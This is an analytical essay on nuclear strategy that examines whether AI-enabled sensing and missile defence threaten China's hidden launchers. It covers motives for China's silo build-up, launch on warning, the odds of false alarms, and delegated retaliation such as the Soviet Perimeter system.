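Missile defence could reduce the need for near-certainty, because a first strike would not have to destroy every launcher if American interceptors could reliably stop a few warheads. Pimpale says this is what makes the scheme viable, and CSIS notes that a retaliation by fewer than 30 warheads is within the range that supporters of stronger defences want to intercept.

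Existing defences could not stop that many. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If 30 warheads were incoming and every interceptor was aimed at a real one, 14 warheads would face two interceptors and 16 would face one. On average, about ten would get through. CSIS estimates each warhead's yield at 425 kilotons, roughly thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

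The same interceptors would do far better against five warheads. The United States could fire eight interceptors at each warhead and have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five, if the interceptors failed independently. Better sensing and missile defence therefore reinforce each other. Cutting the number of surviving warheads from 30 to five could matter a great deal to a president with 44 interceptors, even though neither strike would disarm China by itself.

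China can undo much of this with light decoys that drift through space alongside the warheads. If each of the five warheads travelled with nine decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, the interceptors would face 50 objects. With 44 interceptors, each fired at a different object, the defence would have less than a 5 per cent chance of stopping all five warheads. AI might help radars and infrared sensors recognise the real warheads, but Winter-Levy pointed out that the software would need reliable data on Chinese decoys, and that China could hide how they behave or mislead observers during its missile tests.

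Interceptors closer to China could attack missiles before they released decoys. In 2011 Wu expected Chinese missiles to face three layers of defence after 2018, beginning with SM-3 IIA interceptors near China's coast. If three layers each stopped half of the warheads that reached them, about four out of 30 would get through. More would get through if the layers all relied on the same satellite or confused decoys with warheads in the same way.

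Pimpale proposes a much larger defence, with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale's case that it could be affordable depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which gives the side building missiles a cost advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, that advantage would shift to the side building interceptors.

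That example requires the price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts that AI will reduce costs tenfold. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and any misses would raise the cost of stopping each missile above that.

Orbits make the comparison worse for the defence. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world, so only a small share of the interceptors would be near China when it launched its missiles. If that share were one in 200, an orbiting force of 100,000 would have 500 in position, which might be plenty against 22 surviving launchers. But for every extra missile China could fire at once, the defence would need 200 more interceptors in orbit, which would cost $20 million even at $100,000 each. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, which narrows the gap, but China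 could add decoys or attack the satellites.

Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a missile defence system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not a force the size of Russia's. He also noted that a country facing a perfect defence could deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a government could try to smuggle a weapon into an enemy's territory before a war.

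Whether a strike would count as a failure if ten warheads got through is partly a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons is not worth much if the rest would still devastate the attacker's country. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Kristensen and colleagues think China may already have assigned more than 400 warheads to its intercontinental missiles. If a strike cut retaliation by such a force to 30 warheads, and missile defences cut it to ten, many millions fewer people would die than in a full Chinese attack. But a president who could still avoid the war would be comparing ten nuclear explosions with none.

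## Is fear of being found driving China's nuclear build-up?

Fear of being found is probably one of several reasons China is building more nuclear weapons, but outsiders don't know how much it matters to Xi Jinping, China's leader, compared with the others. The AI systems of 2026 can't have started the build-up, because China began work on its new silo fields in March 2020, before those systems existed.

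### From about 200 warheads to 620

The Pentagon put China's nuclear warhead stockpile in the low 200s in 2020. Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 in 2026 and think China has the fastest-growing arsenal of any nuclear power.

The new silos are the most visible part of this growth. China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in its northern deserts, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also building 30 in mountains farther south and east for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5, which will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48.

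Nobody outside the Chinese and US governments knows how many of the desert silos are in use, and commercial satellite images have not confirmed the Pentagon's judgement that more than 100 probably hold missiles. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers must be empty, many of them probably new silos.

This uncertainty affects the warhead count too. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their figure of 620 is not a fully independent check on the Pentagon's.

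The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Growing from 620 to 1,000 would mean adding about 95 a year, close to the average between 2020 and 2024. But the Pentagon reported in 2025 that production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues think the forecast just extends the growth rate of 2019–2023. Extending that rate to 2035 gives 1,500 warheads, a figure the Pentagon published in 2022 and left out of its next three reports.

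American forecasts made in 1984 and 1999 were far too high. The Pentagon's 2021 forecast of 700 warheads by 2027 looks more reasonable so far. Reaching 1,000 warheads by 2030 is possible, but it depends on decisions that China may not have made yet, such as how many silos to fill and how many warheads to put on each missile.

### What more launchers buy

Suppose China has 100 launchers, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving an American attack. On average, ten would survive. If better sensing cut that chance to 5 per cent, China would need 200 launchers to keep the same average. The number of launchers needed is the number of survivors wanted divided by each launcher's chance of surviving, so halving that chance doubles the number needed.

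The table extends this calculation. Its last column gives the attacker's chance of complete success if China keeps its 100 launchers and builds no more, assuming that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'.

| Each launcher's chance of surviving | Launchers needed for ten survivors on average | Chance that an attack destroys all of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.003% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.6% |
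| 2% | 500 | 13% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 37% |

A government that was content with first-strike uncertainty would not need to build more launchers if each one's chance of survival fell from 10 to 5 per cent, because an attacker would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. If survival is the reason for China's build-up, its leaders must either fear a much greater loss of concealment or think that a few surviving missiles are no longer enough. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham favours the second explanation in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (2023). She thinks China has raised the amount of damage it believes it must be able to do, and most likely wants to end America's ability to limit that damage.

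Missile defence gives China another reason to want more surviving warheads. On Pimpale's figures, about ten of 30 incoming warheads would get past America's 44 interceptors. If only ten were incoming, the United States could fire four or five interceptors at each, and on average only about 0.3 of a warhead would get through. Tripling the number of incoming warheads thus raises the number that get through about thirtyfold, so China might want extra missiles even if its launchers were as well hidden as ever.

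China can also put more warheads on each missile. The DF-41, its newest intercontinental missile in service, can carry up to three, so ten surviving DF-41s could deliver 30 warheads. But an attacker can then destroy three warheads by hitting one missile.

Building launchers is a slow way to counter better software. An improvement in image recognition can help an attacker find every launcher of the same type at once, while China has to build each new launcher and train its crew. But the attacker also needs more weapons to destroy the added launchers, and better software can't supply them.

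### Silos that satellites can see

Most of China's new launchers are silos in the desert, where satellites can easily find them. The silos can still protect China's mobile launchers by using up American warheads. They are about three kilometres apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two of them, so each would have to be targeted separately. Firing two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

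An attacker that doesn't know which silos hold missiles has to guess where to aim. Suppose 100 of the 320 silos are full, and the attacker can spare 200 warheads. If it fires two warheads at each of 100 silos picked at random, it will hit about 31 missiles and miss the other 69.

The shell game fails if the attacker watches the missiles going in. Analysts look for signs of loading in satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues concluded, for example, that the covers over the Yumen silos in 2024 were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. The Pentagon's claim that more than 100 silos are loaded suggests that American intelligence can see things that commercial satellite images don't show. If the United States knows which silos are full, the empty ones offer little protection. But the Pentagon may have estimated the total another way, such as from missile production. China can't tell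 from the published number how much the United States knows.

China may simply be digging silos faster than it can produce missiles, rather than having planned a shell game. Silos also have ordinary military advantages. In *Raising the minimum*, Lyle Goldstein (2022) cites Chinese naval researchers who studied America's silos and listed precision, quick launch, simple command and lower cost among their benefits. (He is not the Avery Goldstein who argued in 2000 that China's weak force could still deter.) A Chinese military textbook cited by Cunningham says silos hide launch preparations but are vulnerable once an enemy finds them.

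The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) reports speculation by some analysts that China wanted satellites to find a silo field in Xinjiang, which is close to a "re-education" camp that foreign researchers were already watching. The location is weak evidence of intent, since a flat desert beyond the reach of American cruise missiles is an obvious place for silos.

A simple fear of being found does not easily explain why China chose silos, which are easier to find than trucks. China had spent nearly three decades moving its missiles from silos to trucks. Cunningham suggests that it may have returned to silos because it worried about mobile launchers, including their chances of survival, communications and cost. A government that expected its trucks to become almost as easy to find as silos would have less reason to pay for trucks. But China has not given up on hiding its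 missiles. It has increased the number of launchers in its DF-31A brigades from six to 12 and apparently finished a third base for the mobile DF-41.

Even CSIS, which expects few missiles in silos to survive an attack, thinks the silos may make the United States more reluctant to attack.

### What Chinese researchers write about AI

Chinese military researchers are worried about AI. Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an article published on 23 November 2026. The studies warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the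 Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said America's lead in advanced chips added to the worry.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". If a missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, cutting the decision from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would reduce by more than two-thirds the area a moving launcher could reach before impact.

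The 90-second claim is a prediction about what the United States could do, and Stanciuc gives no calculation to support it. It also matters less for a planned disarming strike than it may seem, because a president would approve such a strike before launch, perhaps days before. Faster decisions would help mainly with launchers that American sensors found after the attack had begun, and only if the president had let officers or software choose new targets without further approval.

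The studies are good evidence that many Chinese researchers have this fear, but weaker evidence that China's leaders share it. In *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article*, Gregory Kulacki (2024) recalled a colleague from China's nuclear weapons laboratory warning him that "people who know don't publish, and people who publish don't know". Kulacki was criticising an earlier Times article that drew on dozens of Chinese military reports and studies to suggest that Chinese strategists had begun to see nuclear weapons as a way to intimidate other countries. He traced two of its most alarming sentences to a two-page article by Chen Jiaqi, who was working with graduate students at a former military logistics institute. Chen's article, which a magazine had printed next to a study of temperature and humidity monitoring in ordnance stores, mentioned nuclear weapons only in passing.

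The Academy of Military Science is a much more serious source than Chen, but its researchers don't decide how many silos to build. Cheng notes doubts that experts have much influence under Xi, but suggests that views which get past China's restrictions on nuclear discussion are probably at least acceptable to the leadership. Researchers may also have professional reasons to stress a threat that their superiors already consider important. A review of studies about AI will naturally find many researchers who think AI matters.

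Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military textbook. Cheng reports that the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute compared the 2017 and 2020 editions and found that the later one had dropped references to limits on the country's nuclear forces. Cunningham read the 2020 edition herself and found that it still called for a "lean and effective" arsenal. Both findings can be right, because China has never attached a number to that phrase. For the same reason, China could promise in its November 2025 policy paper to keep nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security", as Liang (2026) reports, while its arsenal was growing.

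The 2026 studies show much more anxiety than Chinese experts expressed a few years earlier. Before 2019, Cunningham and the political scientist Taylor Fravel studied Chinese writings and interviewed Chinese experts. These experts accepted that the United States might be able to reduce the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, but did not think this gave Washington much power to coerce China. They were confident that even limited retaliation would deter an attack.

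The experts may have changed their minds since then, but the two sets of evidence also come from different people. Many of the recent studies are by military researchers writing about AI, while Cunningham and Fravel asked a wider group about nuclear strategy. The military has long been keener than civilian leaders on a larger force. Cunningham notes that Chinese officers had been asking since the 1990s, without success, for better regional nuclear weapons, launch on warning and a mix of land, sea and air forces. Their fears may have influenced policy more under Xi because he was more willing to listen, even if the threat had changed little.

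### Rival explanations

Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, examined Chinese-language debates and concluded that China was changing its forces to make sure it could still retaliate. They found that Chinese strategists increasingly saw American non-nuclear capabilities as a threat to China's nuclear forces. The strategists also feared that the United States would use a small number of nuclear weapons in a war, partly because it had developed lower-yield ones. The scholars found little evidence that China had changed its strategy of assured retaliation, but they think China has decided that it needs more to achieve it.

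Cunningham agrees that American capabilities explain part of the build-up but doubts that they explain its scale. Chinese experts' worries had grown steadily, while the building programme was sudden and enormous.

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that better American surveillance could endanger China's weapons but thinks politics matters more. In his account, Xi came to see the United States as a threat to the survival of China's political system. Xi believes that a powerful nuclear force will change how Washington sees the balance of power and make it accept peaceful coexistence. Zhao argues that Xi is acting out of both insecurity and ambition, and cares less about exactly how many missiles would survive an attack than about the impression the force makes.

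Zhao points out that China did not rush to build missiles when President Reagan announced a vast missile defence programme in 1983, or when the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. American improvements since then have been gradual, so they don't readily explain why China built three silo fields at once. This is a good argument against a purely technical explanation, but China was much poorer in 1983 and 2002, and may have wanted a larger force for years before it could easily afford one.

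Zhao also argues that silos are a poor way to counter missile defence, because China could have invested in missiles that manoeuvre around interceptors or approach from unexpected directions, as Russia did. But Zhao concedes that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming strike. The argument therefore counts more against missile defence as the main motive than against the idea that China feared losing its hidden launchers.

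Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up, and some still told Zhao in private that they did not understand its military purpose. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior experts, including military ones, were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. This suggests the decision came from the very top, but it doesn't show why Xi made it, since he may have received intelligence about American surveillance that the experts never saw.

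Zhao's last argument is that if American weapons were the main cause of the build-up, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Instead, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any major expansion. But a government that feared its launchers were becoming easier to find might prefer not to say so. The denials are also awkward for Zhao's own explanation, because a force meant to impress the United States works better if China admits to having it. China may, however, have expected the satellite pictures to impress the United States without any official comment.

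Chinese leaders wanted nuclear weapons for status long before Xi. Zhao quotes Deng Xiaoping saying in 1988 that China would not have been called a major power without them, and Xi used similar language in 2016. Because every leader has shared this desire, it cannot by itself explain why the arsenal grew so much faster after 2020. Zhao attributes the faster growth to Xi's belief that relations with the United States would get worse.

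American officials and more hawkish analysts worry that China wants to use its arsenal for coercion, above all over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review said a larger force could give China new options to use nuclear weapons "for coercive purposes". *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) contrasts the changes since the late 2010s with China's earlier posture, which appeared purely defensive.

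In a milder version of this argument, China wants a nuclear shield. It could fight a conventional war over Taiwan with less fear of a nuclear strike if the United States could not credibly threaten one. Goldstein thinks the build-up began for this reason. American officials say Xi has told the armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, which would help explain the speed of the build-up. Cunningham is more cautious because the shield argument depends on China planning its nuclear and conventional forces together. The two were largely separate until at least 2019, and she found little evidence that this had changed.

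The desert silos fit the shield argument better than the idea that China wants to threaten limited nuclear strikes. Intercontinental missiles in Gansu and Xinjiang can threaten American cities, which might keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, but they are badly suited to a small strike on a ship or an airfield. The better evidence that China wants to threaten limited strikes is the accurate DF-26 and the Pentagon's judgement that China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. China might also want those weapons to answer a small American strike with a small one of its own.

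Some officials also say that China is trying to match the American arsenal. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, told a UN disarmament conference in February 2026 that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). To match the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States has deployed, China would have to add nearly 240 a year for five years, more than twice its average pace between 2020 and 2024. Matching the whole American stockpile of about 3,700 would take more than 600 a year. Cheng concludes that parity is probably not China's goal, and the published production figures do not suggest that China could reach it by 2031.

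Survival, status and Taiwan are hard to separate as motives because the same missiles serve all three. A force must be able to survive an attack to shield an invasion of Taiwan, and a rival is unlikely to be impressed by missiles it could easily destroy. Kristensen and colleagues think a combination of motives drove the build-up, including fear of a first strike, missile defence and national prestige. Their explanation is the most plausible, but it is also the hardest to disprove.

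### What had happened by March 2020

China probably decided to build the silo fields in 2019 or earlier, since a project of that size would have taken time to plan. Several American actions came early enough to influence the decision. In 2018 the US Nuclear Posture Review called for new low-yield weapons. In 2019 the United States left a treaty that had banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, and in a review of its missile defences it expressed interest in putting some of them in space. Zhao and Cunningham both mention the first US test of an SM-3 interceptor against an intercontinental missile, but that test came too late to have started the programme. It took place in late 2020, months after construction had begun.

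Chinese analysts were worried about American sensing before then. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, cites a March 2018 article by Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University, who warned that long-range precision weapons could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. Such weapons threaten mobile launchers only if someone can find them. Fear of being found could therefore have influenced the decision to build the silos, as could a more general fear of what AI might do one day. Lieber and Press had publicly listed AI among the threats to hidden forces in 2017, and because silos last for decades, China's planners had reason to think well ahead.

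But the threats that Chinese researchers describe in 2026 are mostly newer than the silos. The United States began launching its large fleet of small spy satellites in 2024 and activated its first squadron for tracking ground targets from space in July 2026. These developments might have led China to continue or speed up the build-up, but they came too late to have started it.

Warhead production hasn't followed the progress of AI either. China's stockpile grew quickly between 2020 and 2023, and the Pentagon then reported a slowdown in 2024, while AI was improving rapidly. If fear of AI determined how fast China built warheads, production should have risen. But corruption in the missile force and limited supplies of plutonium may have held production back, so the slowdown doesn't show that China's leaders were unconcerned.

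China may soon have to decide whether to make new plutonium for weapons, a choice that would reveal more about its motives than building the silos did. It can probably reach about 1,000 warheads with the material it has, but the Pentagon thinks it will need new plutonium this decade to keep expanding. Two reactors that China is building on its south-eastern coast could by some estimates produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kilograms each. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use. If it used them for weapons, it would be doing so after its own researchers had warned about AI, whereas it chose to build the silos before those warnings. Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell whether China's leaders were worried about American sensors or wanted a larger arsenal for other reasons.

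## Would weaker powers turn to launch on warning?

Building more launchers takes years, but a state with missiles in silos may be able to protect them sooner by preparing to fire them before an attack lands. China is working towards this. North Korea and Pakistan probably can't do the same, because they have no warning satellites and enemy missiles could reach them within minutes. They have more reason to authorise officers in advance to fire, or to build a system that passes on the order if their leaders die.

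Launch on warning is the most direct substitute for concealment, because a missile that has left its silo before the attack arrives doesn't need hiding. An attacker could know the coordinates of every silo at Yumen and still destroy only empty ones. In Wu's formula, launch on warning brings *k*, the chance of destroying a missile the attacker has found, close to zero, so *d*, the chance of finding it, stops mattering. Software that finds launchers faster then wouldn't help the attacker. But the defender's leaders would have to decide from sensor data whether to fire nuclear weapons before any had exploded on their territory.

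The missiles also have to be ready to fire within minutes, so China would need to keep warheads on them in peacetime, but it still stores most of its warheads separately.

### Minutes to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China. Li puts the flight time of a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away at 14 minutes. Warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack, but only after the missile rises above their horizon.

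The table gives a rough timeline in minutes after the enemy's launch. It assumes that satellites detect both kinds of missile equally fast, that Chinese radars have a range of 4,000 kilometres, and that crews need four minutes to receive an order, fire and get their missiles clear. An intercontinental missile that flies 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes comes within radar range about 12 minutes before impact. The submarine's missile is within range from the start, but the table assumes it takes five minutes to climb into the radars' view.

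| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar confirms the attack | 18 | 5 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 26 | 10 |
| Impact | 30 | 14 |

A leader who acts on the satellite alert alone has 22 minutes to decide in the first case and six in the second. A leader who waits for radar has eight minutes in the first case and five in the second. Waiting for radar therefore uses up most of the extra time that an intercontinental missile's longer flight allows. Officers also have to reach the leader and explain the alarm in the time left.

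The submarine column is closer to what China would face, since CSIS's simulated strike on the silos used submarine warheads. On Pimpale's flatter path, a missile fired from 2,000 kilometres away would land in ten minutes, leaving two minutes to decide after the satellite alert. But the Yumen and Hami silo fields are about 2,000 kilometres from the sea, so a submarine would have to come very close to the coast to fire at them from that distance.

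### China's "early warning counterstrike"

China's term for launch on warning is "early warning counterstrike". The Department of Defense thinks China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

CSIS gave a total of three warning satellites and Kristensen and colleagues later gave five, mainly because the figures are for different dates. A War on the Rocks article on the Pentagon's 2024 report also gave "at least three". The Pentagon's 2025 report says China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025 but gives no total. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the Pentagon had changed the format to focus on new information. Five is the best available figure for early 2025.

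The number may have grown since. According to isstracker.pl's *China launches new TJS satellite, commercial Kinetica-1 lofts 9 spacecraft*, two later satellites from the same secretive series went into elongated orbits that keep them over the northern hemisphere much of the time. Such orbits would suit missile warning, but China hasn't said what the satellites carry.

China also practised firing quickly in December 2024, when it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The US Department of Defense took this as a sign that China could fire many silo missiles at short notice. The department also believes that China has loaded missiles into its new silos, and that they are "very likely" there to be fired at short notice.

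Kristensen and colleagues describe a more ambiguous exercise from November 2021, in which a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The normal procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to "launch on the spot", and they fired before the simulated missile arrived. The Chinese account did not mention whether the unit's missiles were nuclear or conventional. A nuclear unit would have needed an order from the Central Military Commission, and five minutes is very little time to get one. The drill shows that at least some crews practise firing under attack, but it is weak evidence of a plan for nuclear war.

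### Does it break the no-first-use pledge?

Chinese writers who favour launch on warning argue that it is compatible with no first use. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* held that China could fire after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded. On this view, the enemy has used nuclear weapons first by launching them, so China's response is retaliation.

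Not everyone accepts this. Cunningham and Fravel classed launch on warning as a "first-use posture" in 2015. They also found that Chinese military doctrine described only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. In an April 2026 report, the Chinese government promised a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack", which leaves open whether a missile still in flight would count as an attack.

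The Chinese argument also depends on the warning being correct. If China launched on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first, whatever its leaders believed. The same would be true if it mistook a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a Chinese expert who warned that no one can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight is carrying a nuclear warhead. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft so that it can shoot them down, not to trigger nuclear retaliation.

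Kristensen and colleagues doubt that China has formally changed its policy. They argue that the drills and faster missiles could just as easily be meant to help the force disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. China has kept liquid-fuelled missiles in silos for decades, intending to launch them in a crisis before an attacker could destroy them, so the idea is older than the new silos. The warning satellites might also serve a future missile defence system.

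These are good reasons to doubt that China will formally change its policy, but whether it does may not matter much. Once China has the satellites, the radars and armed missiles in silos, its leaders could decide to launch on warning in the middle of a crisis. American planners would have to allow for that whatever China's policy was.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose a warning system has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real attack and a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a false alarm on any given day, or about one false alarm every three years on average. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is one in a million each day. Over a million days, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and about one attack, which the system would probably detect. An alarm would therefore have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real.

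In a severe crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to 1 in 1,000. Over a million such days, the system would detect 950 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 999 false alarms. An alarm would now have about a 49 per cent chance of being real, even though the sensors had not changed.

The table shows how much two improvements would help: software that makes false alarms ten times rarer, and a rule that two independent sensors, each as good as the original, must both report an attack.

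| Daily chance of attack | One sensor | One sensor, a tenth of the false alarms | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

The second sensor helps far more than the better software, but the pair would miss about 10 per cent of real attacks instead of 5 per cent, and waiting for radar would leave less time to respond. Even with both sensors, an alarm in quiet times would be about as likely to be false as real.

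Leaders can't measure the daily chance of attack, so they have to estimate it. If they believe it is 1 in 100 when it is really one in a million, they will think a single sensor's alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is 0.1 per cent. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore make a false alarm more convincing.

*Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), recounts the best-known case. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a computer error and did not report the warning to his superiors. He was using knowledge that the system lacked. Petrov later explained that it had shown only five missiles, and that he would have expected a real attack to involve many more.

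His superiors might have been easier to convince, because Soviet leaders were unusually worried about an American first strike that year. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that was supposed to estimate the risk of such a strike. Officials gave it mostly data that fitted their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise that November.

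A hidden force gives leaders time to find out whether an alarm is real. If enough launchers would survive an attack, leaders risk little by waiting, and a false alarm is exposed when no warheads arrive. If leaders think the enemy has found the launchers, waiting may mean losing nearly the whole force, so they have more reason to act on a doubtful alarm. This pressure exists even if the launchers are still well hidden.

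### China's safeguards against false alarms

American commanders require two different kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack before any retaliation, a rule called *dual phenomenology*. With both satellites and radars, China could adopt this rule too. Richter and Tom think it probably hasn't, though they concede that outsiders can't be confident.

Their evidence comes mostly from Chinese technical papers. Three researchers proposed comparing several radar scans to see whether an object moved as a missile would. Others, at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural checks that might slow a launch. An earlier review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missing a real threat.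 In 2025 a Chinese military university praised a missile force researcher for removing security measures that had slowed command.

Several Chinese teams want to use AI for sensor fusion in missile warning. Fusion can keep the system working when one sensor fails, but it may also hide how much the sensors agree. If a program reports an attack with a 98 per cent confidence level, an officer may not know whether both a satellite and a radar detected the missiles or only the satellite did, with high confidence. A warning based on the satellite alone deserves much less trust. China could avoid this problem by showing officers each sensor's result alongside the combined one.

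Richter and Tom's worry is reasonable, but engineers who write about sensors don't set China's launch procedures, and a government this secretive might not publish its safeguards. Some Chinese experts have discussed the danger openly. In 2021, a writer in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

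The United States is trying AI in its warning system. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing to weed out false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare an infrared signal with those of past launches, or recognise when a sensor is faulty. Agahi cautions that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political context to judge whether it is a threat. Developers also have no data from real nuclear attacks with which to train or test it.

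### What North Korea and Pakistan could do instead

General Selva's estimate suggests that a North Korean crew needs about twelve minutes to fire a missile, but in the submarine timeline above, the satellite alert comes ten minutes before impact. The crew would be too late even if North Korea had China's satellites and Kim Jong Un decided instantly. South Korean missiles would arrive with even less warning. Pakistan would also get little warning because it borders India, its most likely attacker, and it would have to fetch warheads from storage before it could launch.

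A warning system designed for ballistic missiles might also miss the attacks these countries fear most, because cruise missiles and aircraft give off much less heat than a rising ballistic missile. South Korea would use both against the North's launchers, and an American raid on Pakistan's warhead stores would probably begin with aircraft.

A government can instead delegate launch authority, which doesn't require satellites. For example, it can tell officers that they may fire if they lose contact with the capital after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, so the method is not limited to poor or reckless states.

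Delegation helps ensure that someone can order retaliation, but it doesn't protect the missiles. If the attacker finds and destroys every launcher, the officers will have nothing to fire. Delegation can therefore only supplement concealment, whereas launch on warning can replace it. A government could also let crews fire at the first sign of an attack, but they would then have to judge whether the alarm was false with less information than their leaders have and perhaps no one to consult.

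The risk of a mistaken launch also grows with the number of crews able to fire. Suppose 24 crews each have a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of firing without good reason. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 7 per cent. Delegation would also require Pakistan to give its crews complete weapons, which would make theft easier.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to delegate launch authority only after an attack had begun. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who would decide whether to fire. The system may still exist in some form.

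*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. In one respect it was safer than launch on warning, since leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, confident that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed them. It also required actual explosions, so a false report like the one Petrov received could not have set it off alone.

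North Korea could probably build something similar without advanced AI, since it would need only a short list of rules. Its 2022 law already calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. But South Korea plans to kill the North's leaders with conventional weapons, which produce no nuclear radiation. To respond to such an attack, North Korea would need a looser trigger, such as conventional explosions in the capital followed by a loss of contact. An accident combined with a communications failure, or a cyberattack on the network, might then look like the start of a war.

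Like other forms of delegation, Perimeter works only if some missiles survive. A similar system would add nothing to North Korea's deterrent if American sensors had already guided weapons to every launcher.

### Would an automated threat be believed?

A government might want to automate retaliation to make its threats more convincing. Using nuclear weapons against a stronger nuclear power may be suicidal, so the enemy may expect a human leader to back down out of fear, which a computer does not feel. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating retaliation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

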